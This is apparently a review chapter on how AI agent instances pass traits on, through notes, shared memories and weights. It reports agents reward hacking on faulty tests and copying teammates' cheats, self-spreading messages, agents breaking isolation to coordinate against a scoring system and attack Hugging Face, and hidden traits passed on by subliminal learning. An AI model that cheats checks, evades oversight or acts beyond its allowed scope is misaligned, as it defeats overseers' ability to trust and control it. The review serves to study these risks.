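Instances can also inherit finished work. Tan, Chin and Zhang's (2026) *AGENTGA* evolves the starting conditions of agents that enter data-science competitions on the website Kaggle. Each new agent, or child, begins a fresh conversation but can open a copy of its parent's workspace, which contains code, notes, a log of attempts and a summary. Some children receive the workspaces of two parents. A child replaces the best agent in its line only if it gets a better score.

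The researchers compared this arrangement with two others, using the same model and the same nominal limit on attempts. The score is the share of human teams that the system outranked, averaged over 16 competitions.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent in one long conversation | 61.2% |
| Many fresh agents, inheriting nothing | 65.8% |
| Many fresh agents, inheriting their parents' workspaces | 71.1% |

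The upward trend across all three is statistically significant, but the last step, which concerns inheritance, is less certain. The system with inheritance ranked higher in 11 competitions and lower in four, and the 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from −0.8 to 12.3 points. The agents without inheritance also stopped earlier, because the system ends a run after three rounds without progress. When the researchers let them use all 20 rounds, their average rose to 67.3%, narrowing the gap to about four points.

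Children with an inherited workspace beat the current best agent in their line in 70.7% of contests, compared with 17.8% for children that started from scratch. The first group had an obvious advantage, because they could rerun the best solution so far and then improve on it, while the others had to rediscover it. The result shows that inheritance lets agents build on earlier work, but not how much it improves the final product.

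The children used what they inherited. All 717 that ran with a parent's workspace opened it, and the typical child did so less than 2% of the way through its run. Transmission was vertical and could continue for up to 19 handoffs. A child received only its immediate parents' workspaces, not the older ones those parents had received, so a grandparent's idea survived only if a parent had kept it in its own work. In one competition, a line of 17 generations rose from outranking 70.8% of human teams to outranking 99.1%.

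Later generations of agents inherited code and know-how in these experiments, and Tan and colleagues did not look for changes in the agents' goals. Some of the know-how was useless. In another competition, descendants inherited whatever raised the score on the system's own test. Successive generations improved by 10% on that test, but their standing on the real leaderboard fell from 31.5% to 26.0%. This may be because the system's test used randomly chosen data, whereas the competition's test data came from a later period than the training data.

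### Cheating learned from teammates

Instances can also pick up habits from others that are already running. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments by a Harvard Business School researcher in which agents solved programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test, so an honest agent could either fail the test or report the fault. An agent could cheat by writing code that gave the answer the faulty test expected. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, and in most experiments software labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected" according to whether it had passed the tests.

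Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its instances worked alone, 7% cheated. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three models:

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
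|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because a sentence in the team instructions told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat with nothing to copy. So some agents in a team may resemble one another because they read the same instructions, and only the increase from one row to the next is evidence of transmission. Unlike all three models, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time.

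A teammate's cheat seems to influence an agent both by showing that cheating works and by suggesting that it is allowed. When the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so approval has some effect. But in another experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats, 59 still cheated. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, which suggests that the agents picked up the idea of cheating rather than copying the text.

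Agents relied on records of their teammates' work at least as much as on records of their own. All 84 agents that saw an accepted cheat under a teammate's name copied it, compared with 72 of 84 when the record presented the same cheat as their own earlier attempt.

These experiments mostly tested a single horizontal handoff. To test whether cheating spreads further, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so spread depends heavily on the task.

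Warnings helped most when they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat before the software had accepted any cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the cheat had been labelled "accepted".

### Habits that fade or grow along a chain

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that an acquired habit can grow stronger along a chain, although it should fade if every handoff loses something. They first trained small models until the models cheated on automatic tests of their code. Other agents, without this training, then used the small models' submissions as references when writing code for different tasks.

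Models varied widely in how readily they picked up the cheating. When given ten references from the more influential of the two small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the OpenAI models copied and the Claude model refused. The two studies tested different models and different ways of cheating, so a model that resists one bad habit may still pick up another.

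The researchers then removed the original cheats and ran chains of agents, in which each agent used the previous agent's passing submissions as references. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions gradually replaced the cheats. On tasks that the models usually failed, cheating persisted in several chains, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents it increased.

Hu and colleagues explain the difference with a simple condition. Let $x_t$ be the share of passing submissions that cheat, and suppose it is small. If an agent looks at $k$ references, the chance that one of them is a cheat is about $kx_t$. Let $\theta$ be the chance that an agent with one such reference cheats successfully, and $u$ the chance that an agent without any passes. For every attempt, the next pool then gains about $kx_t\theta$ cheats and about $u$ honest solutions, so

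$$x_{t+1} \approx R\,x_t, \qquad R = \frac{k\theta}{u}$$

Cheating spreads if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if $R$ is below 1. Suppose each agent looks at five references, and one cheat among them has a 10% chance of leading the agent to cheat too. If 80% of honest attempts pass, $R$ is about 0.6 and cheating dies out. If the tasks are so hard that only 30% pass, $R$ is about 1.7 and cheating spreads, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat.

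Along the growing chains, the code also acquired more comments defending the cheat, and the comments became more persuasive. By the sixth handoff, this code influenced some other models far more than the original had. In a test where agents could revise code that had failed, Qwen3-235B cheated in 15.8% of cases after seeing the original cheats and in 82.8% after seeing the sixth-generation ones. For Claude Opus 5, the two figures were nearly the same, 32.5% and 36.2%. The formula for transmission fidelity given earlier, $F^n$, allows only for loss, so it doesn't describe a habit whose justification becomes more persuasive as agents pass it on.

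The cheating began as a difference in the small models' weights, but it reached the other agents through code and comments, without changing their weights. It also spread through a shared memory of past submissions and through plans that the small models wrote for other agents to carry out. Transmission was horizontal between teammates and closer to vertical in the chains, where each agent worked from its predecessor's output.

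### What survives when the context is gone

In Vaid's main experiments, the agent could see the cheat. A lasting habit should survive a change of task and the loss of the original context, but the results were much weaker when this was tested. Agents first solved one problem, with or without an accepted cheat in view, and then a second problem with an empty record. When both problems came in one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen the cheat and 32% if it had not.

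The conversation carried the habit over to a new task, but the notes preserved only 7 points of the 38-point difference, or about 18%. With 168 agents in each group, even those 7 points could be chance.

Vaid's notes had a weak effect, whereas notes in the overwork study did carry a shift in attitudes, possibly because Hall and colleagues asked their agents to record the most important things they had noticed, and the repeated rejections were the most noticeable feature of the job. Survey opinions may also be easier to shift than a decision to break an explicit rule.

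Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, followed traits through up to ten handoffs with the context wiped each time. Two agents met, exchanged messages and saved whatever they wanted in files. The software then erased their conversation, and an agent that had adopted the message went on to meet a new one. The messages promoted a belief or an action and asked the reader to pass them on. They were not ordinary experience, because the researchers had bred them for their ability to spread, using an algorithm that repeatedly altered the most successful ones. (The idea that a value can spread because it leads its holders to spread it comes up again in connection with selection.)

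Many messages kept spreading after losing their original content. One began as a call for AI rights and ended as a vaguer practice of treating the next mind in the chain as real. Another began as an argument for American dominance and, several handoffs later, was only a claim that agents' existence depended on the stability of the kind of computer they ran on. Agents had retold the messages in their own words and blended them with the default instructions in their personality files. The messages that kept their content usually included an instruction to copy the text exactly.

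Where an agent saved the message also mattered. In tests with messages that promoted an action, 88% of the agents that adopted one saved it in the personality file, which the software added to the system prompt in every session. These agents infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. Agents that saved the message in an ordinary file did so in 17%, mostly because they didn't try to pass it on. The failure was on the sender's side in 68% of meetings. The agents chose the file themselves, so those that used the ordinary one may have been less committed to the message from the start. Still, a successor often ignores a file that it has to open.

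Several things stopped the spread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on self-spreading messages even when they were in its own personality file. Other agents became almost completely immune when their personality file included a paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas, and some of them persuaded infected agents to delete the message. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on. Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a small imitation of Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, and their ordinary messages failed to spread there. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at such messages but no evidence that any was very successful.

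Neither study used ordinary compaction, but a compaction summary resembles the handoffs they tested, because a model writes it in its own words and leaves things out. A habit that an instance picked up from examples and never described would probably weaken once the examples are gone. A rule that the instance copied word for word into a file it reads at every start should last much longer. Compaction could therefore help by removing the experience that made an instance less careful, or do harm by dropping a restriction that a client mentioned once at the beginning of the job.

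The overwork study also suggests that checking a summary for suspicious statements would not be enough, since notes that hardly mentioned politics still shifted political attitudes.

### Cases outside controlled experiments

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they used the board to look for ways to fool the scoring system. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

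Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that started the board passed its work on to a newcomer as its own computing budget ran down. The newcomer had the same task and, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, a larger budget. It became one of the board's main organisers and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the newcomer, often through other agents that had delegated part of their own assignments.

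The founder also passed on a mistake. It told the newcomer that the scoring system would check how an agent had obtained its answer, and the newcomer organised much of its work around evading this check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented the check. A shared mistake is often good evidence of copying, because those who work independently seldom make the same one. It is weaker evidence here, since agents could have picked up the same mistake from the research paper about the test.

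The founder treated the newcomer as an heir, but the transmission was horizontal, because the newcomer had been started separately by OpenAI and had found the board on its own. Like the shared memory store in the earlier example, the board let any agent that found it read what others had left there.

Findings, techniques and assignments clearly passed between these agents, but it is less clear that goals did. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to discover the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. They may therefore have had that goal beforehand, because they shared an impossible task and similar training. The plan to attack Hugging Face is better evidence that goals were transmitted, because it grew out of work on the board and hundreds of agents took it up. Some cited their peers' participation as a reason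 to continue. But for most, the attack seems to have been a new means to the goal they already had.

Anderson describes a similar case from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Instances of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories, and used accounts that other agents had created. Agents in one run could therefore use what agents in another had left behind, although nobody had meant the runs to share anything.

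Public posts can serve as the same kind of store. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change to the software around the model, which for about 16 hours had made Grok prone to echo extremist posts by users. The opinions came from people, so that part of the episode was not inheritance between instances. About a week later, xAI reported that when users asked its new version, Grok 4, for its surname, it searched the web, found the widely shared "MechaHitler" posts, and gave that as the answer. The name had passed horizontally from earlier instances to later ones through other people's posts. By xAI's account, only the name was passed on, and the company dealt with the problem by changing Grok's instructions.

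## Inheritance through changed weights

If the firm likes how bookkeeper 412 works, it can copy 412's notes, but it can also train a model on 412's work until the model behaves like 412. Instances started from the new weight file then work like 412 even if they never receive 412's folder.

Engineers can pass on what an instance has learned by training a model on transcripts of its own work, by training it on another model's outputs, or by combining the weights of models that were trained separately. Each method loses or distorts some of what the original instance had learned, but copying the resulting weight file loses nothing further.

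### Exact copies of a changed file

Suppose training moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.52. When the firm saves the new file, the computer calculates new check bits and a new hash from it. If a bit flips later, the error-correcting code restores 0.52, because the check bits were calculated from the new file. The code therefore preserves the change as reliably as it would have preserved the original. Comparing the two hashes would show that the file had changed, but not whether the change was an improvement.

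Suppose training captures 60% of what 412 learned. The thousandth copy of the new file still has that 60%. If a line of bookkeepers passed on the same knowledge through summaries that each kept 60%, less than 1% would remain after ten handoffs. The firm avoids this repeated loss only while it copies the file. If it trains each new model on the previous one's outputs, every generation can lose more.

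### Moving memories into weights

The most direct method is to fine-tune a model on records of successful work. Each record shows a situation and the action an instance took, and training makes that action more likely in similar situations. Training the model this way is easier than telling when it has learned enough to work without the records.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRAM*, describe a system that tests this separately for each skill. An agent collects records of its own attempts and of demonstrations by a stronger model, and the system trains an adapter on the useful ones. It then sets the trained model, working without the records, against the original model working with them. The records for a skill leave the searchable memory only if

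$$A_W - A_M \ge \delta \quad\text{and}\quad A_W > \alpha$$

where $A_W$ is the trained model's score on test questions and $A_M$ is the original model's score. The margin $\delta$ can be slightly negative, which allows a small loss, and $\alpha$ is a minimum score.

In one experiment, the store held 600 records across five question-answering skills. Three skills passed, so the system archived 331 records. The researchers then compared several ways of removing records, using the same trained adapter each time. The score measures how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

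| Policy | Records still searchable | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 600 | 71.1 |
| Remove records for skills that passed the test | 269 | 70.9 |
| Remove the same number at random | 269 | 67.6 |
| Remove nearly everything after training | 13 | 66.8 |

Training had made some records unnecessary, while others still helped. The experiment is weaker evidence about an agent's own experience, because 584 of the 600 records came from official training answers. Another test, on simulated household tasks, used records that agents had collected. The original model completed 82.1% of these tasks with its records, and the trained model completed 85.1% without them. The full system, which used records only where they still seemed useful, reached 90.3%.

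### Training on a predecessor's outputs

A firm might repeat this process every year, training each new model on the outputs of the last. A trait such as flattery could then grow, fade or stay the same. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave each model one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. They then used its outputs to train a fresh copy of the original model, and repeated the step. Another model scored how strongly each generation showed the trait, from 1 to 100.

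Most traits held steady or faded. With enough examples per round, one trait lasted through at least 20 rounds. In a version where the models wrote free-form documents, the trait grew by 15 points or more in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers instilled it with 24 examples but almost vanished when they used 26. When a trait did grow, the writing usually got worse, and one line of optimistic models ended up producing little except lucky emojis.

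When the researchers kept the weights from one round to the next and trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, traits grew across a wide range of settings, often while the text stayed fairly coherent. Restarting from the original weights in each round mostly prevented this. A provider that keeps updating one model according to users' preferences would be closer to the first setup. If users reward flattery, each update could make the model more flattering.

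### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these experiments, the training data contained examples of the trait. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a new model can acquire an unwanted trait even after every example of it has been removed from the data. They named this effect subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design, which they largely followed themselves:

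1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as the same base model but has no instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often ends up naming cats more than it did before, although it has trained only on numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in the original study removed between 23% and 38% of the number data. Cloud and colleagues also passed traits through computer code and written reasoning. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they found it for only four animals in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B.

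In this design the teacher's weights never change. Its preference for cats comes from an instruction in its context, but the student ends up with a similar preference in its weights. A difference that began as temporary text can therefore become part of a file that computers copy exactly. If the firm trained a new model on 412's spreadsheets, that model might also acquire some of 412's other tendencies, even if the spreadsheets contained no mention of them.

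### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. The central step is short. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared weights, and suppose the teacher takes one small training step to reduce some loss $L_T$, such as a penalty for not preferring owls. Its weights change by

$$\Delta_T = -\varepsilon\,\nabla L_T$$

The student now learns to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs, such as lists of numbers. Let the matrix $J$ describe how much each of those outputs changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

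$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

To see what this does to the student's preference for owls, multiply the student's change by the gradient of the teacher's loss:

$$\nabla L_T \cdot \Delta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \le 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step can't make the student worse by the measure used to train the teacher. It makes the student prefer owls slightly more unless the teacher's training left the number outputs unchanged. The same weights produce both animal names and numbers, so adjusting the student's weights to imitate the numbers also changes its preference.

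If the student starts from different weights, it has a different $J$, and the last expression is no longer a square. The theorem then guarantees nothing, but it doesn't rule out transfer. Even with shared weights, it applies only to a small step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. A teacher given an instruction in its prompt keeps its original weights, though Dherin and colleagues showed that its context has much the same effect as changing them.

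*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a single direction in the model's internal activity carries most of the trait the student learns. When the researchers pushed the teacher's activity in that direction, students trained on the numbers it generated named cats about 20 times as often as the reference model did. Removing the direction from the training data prevented the effect.

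### How far the effect reaches

Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning for more animals than the original study had, but the effect depended on the rank of the adapter, which limits how complicated a change the adapter can make. Qwen originally named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, it named them in 20.8% with a rank of 8, 50.4% with a rank of 32 and 22.0% with a rank of 256. When the researchers trained all the weights without an adapter, the effect disappeared.

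The effect also depended on the system prompt the student had seen in training. With a rank of 32, removing that prompt cut the share of wolf answers from 50.4% to 12.9%. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and another model, Llama 3.1, showed no effect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used, so nobody can now repeat the strongest original tests.

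Researchers also disagreed about whether shared starting weights are necessary. In August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argued that they are, because the teacher and student must connect the same preference with the same odd pattern of numbers. Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reported transfer without shared starting weights. They trained thousands of students from small Pythia and OLMo models, and counted how many came to favour the teacher's animal more than every student in a control group did.

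| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

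Shared starting weights are therefore unnecessary, but in this test they made the effect much stronger. The advantage was inconsistent when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which contain far more information than the numbers alone. Tang and colleagues also got the effect when training all the weights, so it does not require adapters. But most of their detailed tests used a model with 160 million weights, and their strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language ability.

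The student doesn't always acquire the teacher's exact trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that students often moved towards related colours as well. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often chose the wolverine. A test that counts only the word "wolf" would miss this inheritance.

### A hidden preference over ten generations

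Vo and colleagues tracked a subliminally learned trait past the first student model. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen to prefer owls and had each write lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on each set of lists and had it write the lists used to train the next generation. Only the first model in each line was trained on text about owls.

The first models mentioned owls in every answer about animals. Their students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never did in 300 answers. Losses were smaller after the first handoff, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. If every generation had kept only 55.6% of the previous rate, the tenth would have mentioned owls in about 0.3% of answers.

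Without the default system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls altogether, but its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction typical of owl-loving models. The researchers measured how each tenth-generation model's activity differed from the original's and added that difference to the original model as it wrote. At the strongest setting, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, even without the system prompt. The later models had kept the preference in a form that ordinary questions under the default prompt did not reveal.

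These three lines may overstate how long such traits usually last. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because most of their outputs passed the filter. Other starting models had the same training and mentioned owls just as often, but the filter removed about 98% of the outputs from two out of eight. The trait disappeared in a line started from a model that mostly wrote text instead of numbers.

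### How a line of models loses rare abilities

A model trained on a predecessor's outputs can also fail to inherit something useful. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) uses population genetics to study this. Its basic simulation treats a model's knowledge as a collection of items, each with a frequency. The next model learns from $n$ samples of its parent's output and reproduces the frequencies in those samples.

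Suppose one output in 200 shows how to handle an unusual tax form, and the next model learns from 200 outputs. The chance that none of them includes the form is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{200} \approx 0.37$$

If the form is missing, the child never learns it, and neither do its descendants. The line loses the ability by chance, not selection, through what population geneticists call random drift. Copying the weights exactly avoids this loss, because the copy keeps every ability, however rarely the model uses it.

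The simulation measures diversity, $H$, as the chance that two randomly chosen items differ. On average it declines as

$$H_t = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

Some real neural networks lose variety more slowly than this pattern because they give probability to items they have never seen, and others lose it faster because they concentrate on common items. In one experiment, an image generator learned 30 kinds of handwritten digit, and each new generator learned only from the previous one's images until, after 15 generations, only one kind was left.

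Adding fresh real data prevents much of the loss. In the image experiment, all 30 kinds survived when about 10% of each generation's data was real. For the basic simulation, Gilestro derived how much diversity remains in the long run. When the number of real samples, $m$, is small compared with $n$,

$$H_{\text{long run}} \approx H^{*}\,\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

where $H^{*}$ is the diversity of the real data. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep about 95%, whether the rest of the training set has hundreds of samples or millions. The number of real samples matters, and their share of the total does not. Conservation biologists have a similar rule, that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from losing most of its genetic diversity.

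Keeping a particular rare ability takes far more data. If the ability appears in a share $p$ of real examples, and $m$ real examples are added in a generation, the chance that at least one of them includes it is about $1 - e^{-mp}$. If a tax form appears once in 10,000 real examples, a firm that adds 10,000 of them has only a 63% chance of including the form.

### Recovery by merging

A line can also regain a lost ability from another line that still has it. In one of Gilestro's tests, two image classifiers started from the same trained network and then learned different classes. Each forgot the other's classes and scored about 50% on the whole set. A network with the average of their weights scored 95.5%.

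Having several parents helps less when the parents are alike. If each of $N$ parents has kept an ability with probability $q$, and $\rho$ measures how strongly their losses coincide, the chance that at least one still has it is

$$\rho q + (1-\rho)\left(1-(1-q)^N\right)$$

With three parents and $q = 0.5$, the chance that at least one parent has kept a given trait is 87.5% if their losses are independent, but 57.5% if $\rho$ is 0.8. Merging a thousand identical copies would recover nothing, because they would all have lost the same traits.

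Merging does not always work even when one parent has the needed skill, because averaging weakens any change that only one parent has. Gilestro trained three language-model adapters on different kinds of puzzle and arithmetic problems. On easy problems, a seven-billion-weight model with the adapters merged answered 87% correctly, against 81% with the best single adapter. On hard problems, the merged version did no better than the best single adapter, at 41%. Keeping the adapters separate and sending each question to the right one gave 50%.

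A longer test followed three lines of language models for six generations. Each child started from its parent's adapter, learned one new skill, and practised some examples of old ones. This inheritance is Lamarckian because the child receives skills its parent learned, through a weight file. Lines that never merged kept their old skills and ended with about 80% accuracy across all six skills. Lines that had to merge with another line every generation reached 65%, then fell to 27%.

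Some of the damage came from parents that had learned different answer formats for the same kind of question, such as "yes" or "no" in one and "1" or "2" in the other. One set of weights could not follow both conventions. But these conflicts did not explain when the collapse began, since it also happened in lines that had not yet learned the conflicting skills. Merging with an ancestor from three generations earlier did less harm, leaving accuracy at 66%.

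Federated averaging is a way of merging many models at once. A server sends the same weights to many computers, each trains its copy on local data, and the server averages the changes:

$$W' = W + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the change from computer $k$, $n_k$ is the amount of data it used, and $n$ is the total. Every computer then starts the next round from $W'$.

Suppose the firm did this with its thousand bookkeepers, all with equal amounts of data. If every client had taught the same lesson and this had changed the weights in the same way, the average would keep that change in full. If only 412's client had taught it, the average would shrink the change to a thousandth of its size. All the bookkeepers would then receive the same file. So federated averaging can make acquired changes heritable, but it removes the differences between the instances that acquired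 them.

### Family trees of fine-tuned models

Outside the laboratory, people have already produced large families of altered weight files. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models shared on Hugging Face. It traced family trees using the many model pages that name the model a developer started from. One tree began with an IBM model that had 146 descendants, but only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own. Some lines were almost 40 generations long.

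The researchers compared models' published labels, such as licence, language and task, and the documents describing them. Related models were more alike than random pairs. But on average, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random copying errors would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If each child independently kept 90% of its parent's labels, two siblings would share only about 81%. The siblings' labels and documents must therefore have tended to change in the same direction.

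Licences differed between parent and child in about 15% of cases, mostly moving from restrictive to permissive terms. The stated task differed in 23%. Descendants also tended to list fewer languages, usually keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long.

These trees show variation and descent on a large scale, but Laufer and colleagues did not measure the models' weights or behaviour. A model's label can differ from its parent's because a developer typed something else, and siblings may look alike partly because the same software filled in their pages. About 30% of descendants had documentation that appeared, from its wording, to be automatically generated.

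Developers also picked the parent model, chose the training data and decided whether to publish the result. The family trees are good evidence that developers build new models from altered ones, but not that the alterations came from what instances experienced in use.

### Weights compared with text

Changes spread more slowly through weights than through notes, which one instance can write in seconds and another can read at once. Changing weights usually takes a training run, and a careful firm tests the result before using it. Differences in weights are also rarer, since providers of the largest models retrain one model for everyone.

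Text is also easier to inspect than weights. Anyone can read a note with an instruction to skip the tests. A preference in the weights may be spread over billions of numbers, and, as the owl experiment showed, ordinary questions may not reveal it. Reading the training data may not help either if the data are numbers that look random. Things can be hidden in notes too, as the overwork study found, but an engineer can at least delete one note and see what changes.

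A change in weights takes effect without retrieval, and it survives when the context ends or someone clears the memory store. Further training can weaken it, but reversing it exactly requires a saved copy of the earlier weights. Suppose 412's client leaves and asks the firm to delete everything 412 recorded about the business. An engineer can erase the notes in a minute. But if the firm has already trained a model on them, deleting the notes does not remove what the weights have absorbed, as Yang and colleagues warn, and every copy of that model still has it.

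## Whether selection can act on acquired differences

A computer can copy a note or a fine-tuned weight file exactly, but selection favours one note or file over another only if it leads to more copies of itself. Researchers have done this deliberately. For example, Tan and colleagues kept only the higher-scoring agents in their data-science competitions. In ordinary use, nobody may have decided what counts as success, and several kinds of thing may be gaining copies at once.

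### What gains copies, and who decides

The times in this table are rough.

| What varies | How it gains copies | Who or what chooses | Time between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instance with private notes | An operator starts new instances from it | The operator, often going by users' ratings or measured output | Days to months |
| An entry in a memory store | Instances read it and write similar entries | Retrieval software, clean-up software and the instances themselves | Minutes to days |
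| A team's shared store | An operator gives a copy to a new team | The operator | Weeks to months |
| A fine-tuned weight file | Developers build new models from it | Developers, mostly going by test scores | Weeks to years |

A memory entry can spread even if it makes the instances that read it less likely to be copied. For example, retrieval software may constantly bring up an entry that says "Go through this checklist before every task" because it mentions tasks, and instances that read it may repeat the advice in their own notes. This can happen even if the checklist wastes time. If it does, a firm that copies its fastest bookkeeping instances favours those that have never seen the entry.

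A difference also has to last for many rounds. Suppose one instance in a thousand has some variant, and the variant gains 10% on the alternatives in each round. It needs about 73 rounds to reach half the population, which takes about ten weeks with daily rounds and 73 years with yearly ones. If copying loses the variant one time in ten, the variant never spreads, because 1.1 × 0.9 is less than 1.

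Memory entries go through many rounds of selection and weight files go through few, but weight files keep every detail, while memory entries often lose some when instances reword them. A firm that often copied its best instances whole, including their notes, would combine accurate copying with many rounds of selection.

### Natural selection or domestication

Boudry and Friederich summarize Hendrycks's 2023 argument before replying to it. Hendrycks expects that there will be many AI systems, that some will compete better than others, and that people will keep and copy features of the successful ones. He concludes that Lewontin's conditions will hold. He also predicts that companies and governments will hand over more and more decisions to AI, because those that don't will lose to their rivals. He expects them to adopt the most effective agents, which he thinks "will tend to be deceptive,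 power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

This prediction rests on the claim that natural selection usually produces selfish organisms, and that animals cooperate only under special conditions, such as when they are related or can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that such conditions would hold between people and far more capable AI systems.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because both satisfy the conditions. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will result. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning nobody with foresight chooses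 who reproduces.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, current models are domesticated, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. Domestication doesn't make them safe, since an army could select AI systems for killing, as some breeders have selected dogs for fighting.

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition won't necessarily force developers to select for dangerous traits, because it can also favour safety if customers and regulators demand it. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its workings are so opaque. But for most of history breeders chose what to breed without knowing anything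 about genes, although they sometimes got poisonous potatoes.

Hendrycks suggests that an AI might understand how people select AIs and so hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich object that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so selection would not explain where its selfishness came from. They do agree with him that blind selection could produce the traits he fears if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

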